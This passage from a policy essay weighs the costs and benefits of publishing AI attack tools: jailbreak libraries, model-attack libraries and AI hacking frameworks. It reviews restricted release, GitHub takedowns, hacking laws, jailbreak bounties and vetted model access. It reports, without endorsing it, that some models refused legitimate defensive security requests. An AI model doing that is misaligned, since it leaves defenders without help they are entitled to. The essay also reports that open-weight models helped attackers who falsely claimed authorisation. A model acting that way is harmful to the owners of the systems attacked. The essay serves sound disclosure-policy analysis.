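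Multiplying averages causes a subtler error when the most important defenders already have their own tools. Suppose one of the 50 defenders is a model provider that, without a tool of its own, could gain 4,020 units of protection, and the other 49 are small businesses that could gain 20 each. The average is still 100. The provider has a better private tool, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and the small businesses have none. Since only one defender in 50 already has a tool, s is 0.02, and the formula gives 3,920 units of protection (50 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.98). The real gain is 784 units (49 × 20 × 0.8), because the provider gets nothing from publication.

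Using an average can also overstate the harm that publication adds, if the few attackers who could do the most damage already have private tools. Calculating the added harm for each group separately and then summing the results avoids this error.

### Curious users are not always neutral

Some of the 900 curious users left out of the sum will do something that matters. Suppose 1% of them, nine people, each report a flaw that nobody else would have found. If each report is worth as much as an ordinary defender's work, with a repair chance of 0.8, they add 720 units. The enthusiasts whose public jailbreaks helped model developers in 2022 and 2023 were curious users of this kind.

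If nine others turn to misuse, the damage could easily be larger. They were merely curious before, which implies they had no equivalent tool, so all the harm they cause counts. At 200 units each, they cause 1,800. Even if they are clumsy and manage only 50 each, the total of 450 turns the original +200 into a loss. Headcount does matter here, because a small chance of misuse across a very large audience can add up to a lot of harm.

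That chance depends partly on who the users are. Schneier on Security argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives them dangerous skills also teaches them a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training and are often outsiders whom no profession can discipline. The argument is plausible, but it does not show that most outsiders are dangerous. The jailbreakers in the British survey mostly wanted to have fun, get information or explore the limits.

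Curious users can also do harm without meaning to. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that disrupted the early internet, and according to Inie and colleagues, he wrote it just to see if it could be done. Getting a chatbot to swear hurts nobody, but someone who points an AI hacking framework at a stranger's server out of curiosity may damage it before they understand what the agents are doing. Assuming that curious users are harmless is therefore safer for model-attack libraries than for hacking frameworks.

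A few of the 900 may also learn enough to become testers, a benefit the formula ignores. Practitioners have long given this as a reason to publish, but it takes years to appear and would be hard to attribute to one tool.

### The dual-use gap

Some people who write about AI risk use the phrase "dual-use gap" for the growing distance between the good and the harm that more capable models make possible. They argue that the gains to attackers and defenders do not cancel out, in response to the common point that defenders will have AI too. If both sides become faster and stronger, every mistake does more damage, and anyone without the defensive tools is worse off than before. They also ask who is included when someone says that AI will defend "us".

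The formula supports part of this. If better models double both the protection each defender can gain and the harm each attacker can do, +200 becomes +400 and −1,800 becomes −3,600. Strengthening both sides by the same factor increases the size of a release's net effect but doesn't change whether that effect is good or bad.

The more serious problem is who gets the protection. In the example with a result of +200, the 3,200 units of protection might all go to banks and technology companies, while the 3,000 units of harm fall on schools, clinics and volunteers who maintain free software. The total is positive, but the release has moved harm from organisations that can cope with it to organisations that cannot. This is Bejtlich's objection about the "security one percent", applied to more powerful tools and attacks.

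The usual replies to Bejtlich hold only where protection spreads from large organisations to small ones. Elsewhere, the disagreement is partly moral. Someone who cares only about total harm should accept the release, but someone who gives extra weight to victims who had no chance to defend themselves may reject it.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's account

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe gave a fuller account of when publication helps defence. They focused on AI research, such as programs that write fake news, but most of their factors have a counterpart in the formula. Counterfactual possession, their term for whether someone would have got the knowledge without the publication, corresponds to s for defenders and t for attackers. The availability of a solution and the difficulty of spreading it together determine r.

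Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether both attackers and defenders would have built a tool themselves, while people who argue about publication often forget to consider both sides. Publishing a tool adds little harm if attackers would have built it anyway, and little protection if defenders would have. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defenders of large online platforms are big technology companies with many AI researchers, who are among the people most likely to make the discovery unaided.

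They cautiously concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Their example was a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

That reasoning applies well to jailbreaks that produce scams or disinformation. It applies less directly to AI hacking frameworks, because the flaws they exploit have technical fixes, even if many system owners are slow to apply them.

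Shevlane and Dafoe also consider each side's ability to absorb and use what someone publishes, which has no separate term in the formula. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had not thought of it, working code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not have paid for the training. The form of a publication therefore changes who belongs in D and A, so a researcher should compare several forms before choosing one.

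In the earlier case where the chance of repair is 0.3, open release loses 1,800 units. Suppose the developer instead publishes only a description of the method, which 30 of the 50 defenders and 10 of the 50 attackers can use. With everything else unchanged, protection is 720 units and harm is 600, a gain of 120, whereas even the restricted release made a loss. The size of the gain depends on how hard it is to turn the description into software. If AI coding systems helped two more attackers do so, the gain would fall to zero.

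## Restricted release and what it has achieved

The worked example used a hypothetical restriction, and nobody has measured what share of defenders and attackers a real one keeps out. But companies, hosting sites, legislators and researchers have all tried to limit who gets attack tools, and some of the results are documented. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were public before their owners withdrew them, so tools that were controlled from the start are a fairer test of the claim that restriction fails.

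### Selling only to checked buyers

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets a tester control computers after a break-in as a real intruder would. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling them a licence. An approved customer receives the whole program, and Fortra cannot take back a copy that leaks. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes criminals downloading pirated copies, often of older versions, from illegal marketplaces. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

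Checking buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, as supporters of open publication pointed out in 2019. But Fortra could still act against the leaked copies. In April 2023 it joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat warnings, in a legal and technical campaign. The partners looked for servers running unauthorised copies and sent takedown notices to the companies hosting them. They also seized more than 200 internet domains, mostly under US jurisdiction, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

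Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% over two years. This is the company's own figure, and it counts only copies that somebody found, so it would also have fallen if criminals had learned to hide their servers. Mandiant also saw far less of Cobalt Strike by 2025, but its comparison starts two years before the campaign, so other causes may explain some of the fall.

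Fortra also says that it and its partners now shut down a server within a week of detecting it in the United States, and within two weeks worldwide. That is fast for a legal process but slow compared with an intrusion, which took the group that attacked ConnectWise's customers less than three hours in some cases. Takedowns at this speed mostly stop criminals from using the same server against later victims.

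The campaign was possible because copying Cobalt Strike without a licence is illegal. Metasploit's licence lets anyone copy and change it, so Rapid7 could not accuse a criminal of piracy. A developer who releases an AI hacking framework on similar terms gives up this remedy. Customers of a paid product also get improvements as it develops, while criminals with a cracked copy have to wait for the next leak.

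These figures don't distinguish criminals who stopped attacking from those who just changed tools. AdaptixC2, which ransomware gangs were adopting in 2025, is a free tool that does a similar job. The claim that restriction fails is therefore partly circular, because one company's restriction fails more easily when others give away equivalent tools. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do fits this case better than a question about one product.

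Free alternatives also made restricted release less harmful to honest users. A student who could not afford Cobalt Strike, or a small firm that Fortra turned down, could still learn and test with Metasploit. If every such tool required a purchase and a background check, the restrictions would hurt newcomers much more.

### What GitHub allows

Most public attack tools are on GitHub, so its rules affect how easily people find them. In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, removed a researcher's demonstration of flaws in Microsoft's email server software, although Microsoft had already released a patch. Security practitioners protested, and GitHub rewrote its policy three months later. GitHub conceded in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that people could have read the old wording as hostile to dual-use projects, and said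 that such projects were welcome.

GitHub now says that publishing this kind of research "provides a net benefit to the security community", and assumes that people who post it mean well. In effect, it has accepted the argument that publication helps defenders for the whole category, without weighing individual tools. It makes an exception in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver an exploit or malware in an ongoing attack. It would then usually require people to log in to see the code. GitHub removes code entirely only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and says it does not aim to purge every copy.

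ARTEX does not clearly fall within that exception. Many people abused it, but once they had a copy, they could run it from their own servers without GitHub. If its author had not taken it down, GitHub could have left it online without breaking its own policy.

GitHub is stricter on npm, a service it owns that developers use to install ready-made software components. It regards npm as a place for installing and running code, not for research. Promptfoo's developers distribute it through npm, so GitHub's allowance for research might not protect their library there.

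GitHub's policy faced a harder case in 2026. A researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse published six working exploits for unpatched Windows flaws in about six weeks, starting on 2 April. The researcher said Microsoft had mishandled earlier private reports and never paid the promised rewards. GitHub removed the account on 23 May, according to Reinhardt's *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days*. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft also disabled the researcher's account on its portal for reporting flaws. The researcher moved to the rival site GitLab, which also blocked them within days, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026).

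GitHub's reasons for the ban were unclear when Tom's Hardware covered it in *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026), published four days after the ban, condemns the disclosures but doesn't mention the ban. Attackers had used at least three of the exploits, so GitHub may have relied on its exception for widespread abuse, although that exception covers a specific piece of content and GitHub removed a whole account.

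The removal came too late to keep the code from attackers. Nightmare-Eclipse's GitHub page had shown 456 forks of one exploit, BlueHammer, and 64 of another, RedSun. The security company Huntress saw attackers adopt RedSun and a third exploit, UnDefend, within about a week of their release, according to Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure*. Microsoft patched both on 21 May, two days before the ban. Three of the six exploits still had no patch, and the ban might have slowed down people who didn't know where else to find them. Reinhardt reports copies on other sites and on Telegram, so any delay was probably short.

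This supports the claim that taking down a published exploit fails. But attackers also had RedSun and UnDefend for weeks before customers had a patch, which the researcher could have prevented by warning Microsoft and waiting. If the researcher's complaints are accurate, though, private reporting had already failed once.

Microsoft then made private reporting less attractive. The company said in its statement that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", which many researchers took as a threat. Katie Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, predicted that researchers would trust the company less, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Within a day, dozens of other Windows researchers described bad experiences of their own. On 1 June, Microsoft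 said it had "no intention to pursue action" against researchers who find and publish flaws (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*).

Hosting sites can also hide material that is far less dangerous than an exploit. Indicator describes how GitHub hid the account of Roelof Temmingh, a well-known developer of investigation software, while he was compiling a list of research tools. Two other people, one of them an information security professional in India, said GitHub had restricted their accounts too. None of the three had any warning. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but hiding work overnight harms honest users without affecting criminals who have private copies.

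### Three laws on hacking tools

A criminal law could discourage someone from publishing a tool at all. The laws below differ mainly in what kind of program they cover and what the publisher must intend or believe.

| Law | What the program must be | The publisher's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends someone to use it for such a crime |
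| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends such use, or believes it is likely |
| German criminal code, section 202c | Made for the purpose of computer crime | Is preparing for such a crime |

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention does not criminalise making or sharing programs for authorised testing. It covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, a word that the Council of Europe's non-binding *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) describes as a compromise. The drafters thought prosecutors could rarely prove that a program was exclusively for crime, but they also rejected a ban on every program that criminals might use. They expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools.

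Britain's law is broader. *Computer misuse offences*, the official text of section 3A, makes it a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer offence, even if the program was not designed for crime. The maximum sentence is two years. Rapid7 (2021) argued that this endangers open-source testing tools and demonstration exploits. The concern is understandable, since anyone who publishes a popular attack tool must expect some criminals to download it.

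The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, narrows the offence somewhat. A publisher who merely suspects that a program will be misused has not committed the offence. Prosecutors should consider what the program does and how much thought the publisher gave to who would use it, for example whether they released it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. They should also consider whether the program is widely used for legitimate purposes and has a large installed base.

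These questions favour established tools such as Metasploit. A new AI hacking framework might have the same functions but no legitimate users yet. British law therefore gives developers of new tools a reason to release them to a vetted group first.

One of the Crown Prosecution Service's sentencing examples involves a supplier named Mudd, a teenager who wrote and sold a program for flooding websites with traffic. He also used it himself, and the case involved 1.7 million attacks. The court sentenced him for other computer offences and for hiding the proceeds. His case is very different from prosecuting a researcher who posts code and asks people to use it only with permission.

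German security professionals feared that section 202c would criminalise their work, and several people challenged it in court. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left the section in place but said that it does not cover a program just because criminals could use it. Someone must have written or altered the program intending it for computer crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible. An author who builds a tool for penetration testing and presents it that way is therefore fairly safe.

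Whether these laws could apply to a model-attack library depends on what its users do. All three mainly cover unauthorised access to computers and data, or interference with them. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a case in which an employee who was allowed to open certain customer accounts broke the law by looking at others. Someone who uses a library to trick a company's AI agent into revealing other customers' records is in a similar position. Section 3A might cover even a text file of prompts, because it applies to data as well as programs.

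The laws apply least naturally to jailbreak libraries and safeguard-removal tools, where the danger is in the text a model produces. A person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may break the provider's terms, but if they were entitled to use the chatbot, it is hard to say whose data they have accessed without permission. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model on their own computer has not broken into anything.

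AI hacking frameworks fit the laws much better, because attackers use them to gain unauthorised access. Anyone in Britain who kept offering ARTEX after the FBI's alert might find it hard to deny that they believed criminals would use it. But most distributors of such a tool will probably live outside Britain, and prosecuting a distributor would not retrieve the copies already released.

British ministers have proposed a legal defence for security researchers in a bill aimed chiefly at hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. As planned in May 2026, the defence would cover about 300 of Britain's 69,600 cybersecurity workers, or 0.4%, according to *Policy Pulse*. They would have to be British nationals with chartered accreditation. They could scan for known flaws but not confirm that a flaw is real, and the defence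 would not cover academic research or anything an AI agent does. A credential check this strict would shut out more than 99% of honest testers.

### Withholding prompts and warning developers

AI researchers often restrict what they publish. One common compromise is to release an attack's success rates and the code that runs the test but withhold the prompts that worked, so that readers learn a model is vulnerable without receiving a ready-made jailbreak.

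How much protection restricted release provides depends on the attack. If the jailbreak is a single cleverly worded request, withholding it keeps back nearly everything readers would need to reproduce the attack. But if the paper explains a method for generating requests, readers can produce their own or have a system like Jailbreak Foundry do it for them.

Withholding prompts and replies also makes the results harder to check. For example, outsiders who saw only the success rate from Riegler and colleagues' automated judge could not have discovered that the replies were useless. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing all the prompts and replies to a few reviewers.

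Other researchers warn the developers first. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave them at least six weeks' notice before publishing. That is close to the practice for ordinary software. Reinhardt lists standard periods of 45 days at the CERT Coordination Center and 90 days at Google's Project Zero, which shortens its period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

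Six weeks should be enough for a large company to block one technique in a model it hosts, since Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks. A smaller developer might need longer, and no notice period is long enough to repair every copy of an open-weight model. Advance notice also does little good for a general hacking agent, because its author has no particular vendor to warn.

Researchers can warn developers and still publish everything. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, who created the AdvBench list of harmful instructions, warned the companies whose chatbots they had attacked and then released their code. They argued that the method was straightforward and that any dedicated team could have found it. This is the first premise of the defender-benefit argument, and it was more persuasive for their attack than it would be for one that took a large company months of computing to find.

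*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers justified their work on 15 AI hacking prototypes. Thirteen of the papers describing these prototypes mention ethical considerations. The researchers' main reasons were to make penetration testing available to more people and to prepare defenders for attackers who use AI.

Some of those reasons support publication more strongly than others. To make testing more widely available, people need a tool, or at least a service that runs one for them. Defenders can prepare for AI attacks by reading about what an agent did, which weaknesses it used and how to detect it, and would need the agent itself only to rehearse against it. The review also shows that most of these researchers had thought about misuse, but researchers can discuss misuse and still release everything.

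Companies can also pay people to keep a jailbreak private. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past its safeguards on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single method, and required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

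A bounty rewards the finder and lets the company repair the flaw without giving outsiders anything they can use. But it also keeps the information from other developers, whose models may well have the same weakness, as the tests of JBDistill suggested. Bounty programmes would protect more people if companies shared the method confidentially with their competitors.

Bounties are a better substitute for publishing individual jailbreaks than for publishing attack libraries, because someone looking for a jailbreak still needs software to search with. Companies also choose who takes part and what counts as a success. Experts outside Anthropic's programme found universal jailbreaks that its paid testers had missed.

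### Vetted access to capable models

A company that hosts a model can vet its users without giving them a copy of the model. OpenAI introduced a programme for vetted users in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. It later began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an earlier model that refused fewer legitimate security requests and could examine programs for flaws or malware without their source code.

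OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a further, invitation-only level for researchers who need more capable or more permissive models. Approved users still may not steal data, create malware or test a system without authorisation. Organisations apply through a form, on which they identify themselves, name a contact and explain how they plan to use the access. They must also be willing to answer further questions before and after OpenAI admits them.

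This avoids the main weakness of Cobalt Strike's vetting, which is that a cracked copy keeps working after its owner discovers the theft. OpenAI can close a misused account at once. Attackers can still steal a member's login, just as the ARTEX users stole Amazon customers' credentials for AI models. An identity check also establishes only who the user is, not whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

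Restricting one company's model has less effect once rival models have similar abilities. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By the end of May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable in cyber tests, according to *Policy Pulse*. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so attackers did not automatically gain what Anthropic had withheld. But the finding suggests that one company's restriction delays attackers' access to such abilities by a few months at most. Given how slowly Kenna's customers installed patches, many machines would still be unpatched after a delay of that length.

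The CAIRN attackers used open-weight models, so they did not have to pass any vetting, and the models complied when the attackers falsely claimed to have permission. Vetting users of the best hosted models can still matter if those models find flaws that open ones miss, but only until an open model can find them too.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors for suspicious activity. It warns that these restrictions may affect honest users, including developers and security professionals, while it adjusts the system. It has not said how many legitimate requests it blocks or how many applicants it rejects, so nobody can compare how much the restrictions hinder defenders with how much they delay attackers.

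Restricting access can seriously hinder defenders in an emergency, as Hugging Face's staff found when their preferred model refused to help. Access arranged in advance might have prevented the refusal, but a school or clinic that has never had a serious attack is unlikely to apply before it needs help, and an application that takes days would then be too slow. Companies could reduce this problem by approving incident-response firms and public emergency teams beforehand, so that victims could get help from someone who already had access.
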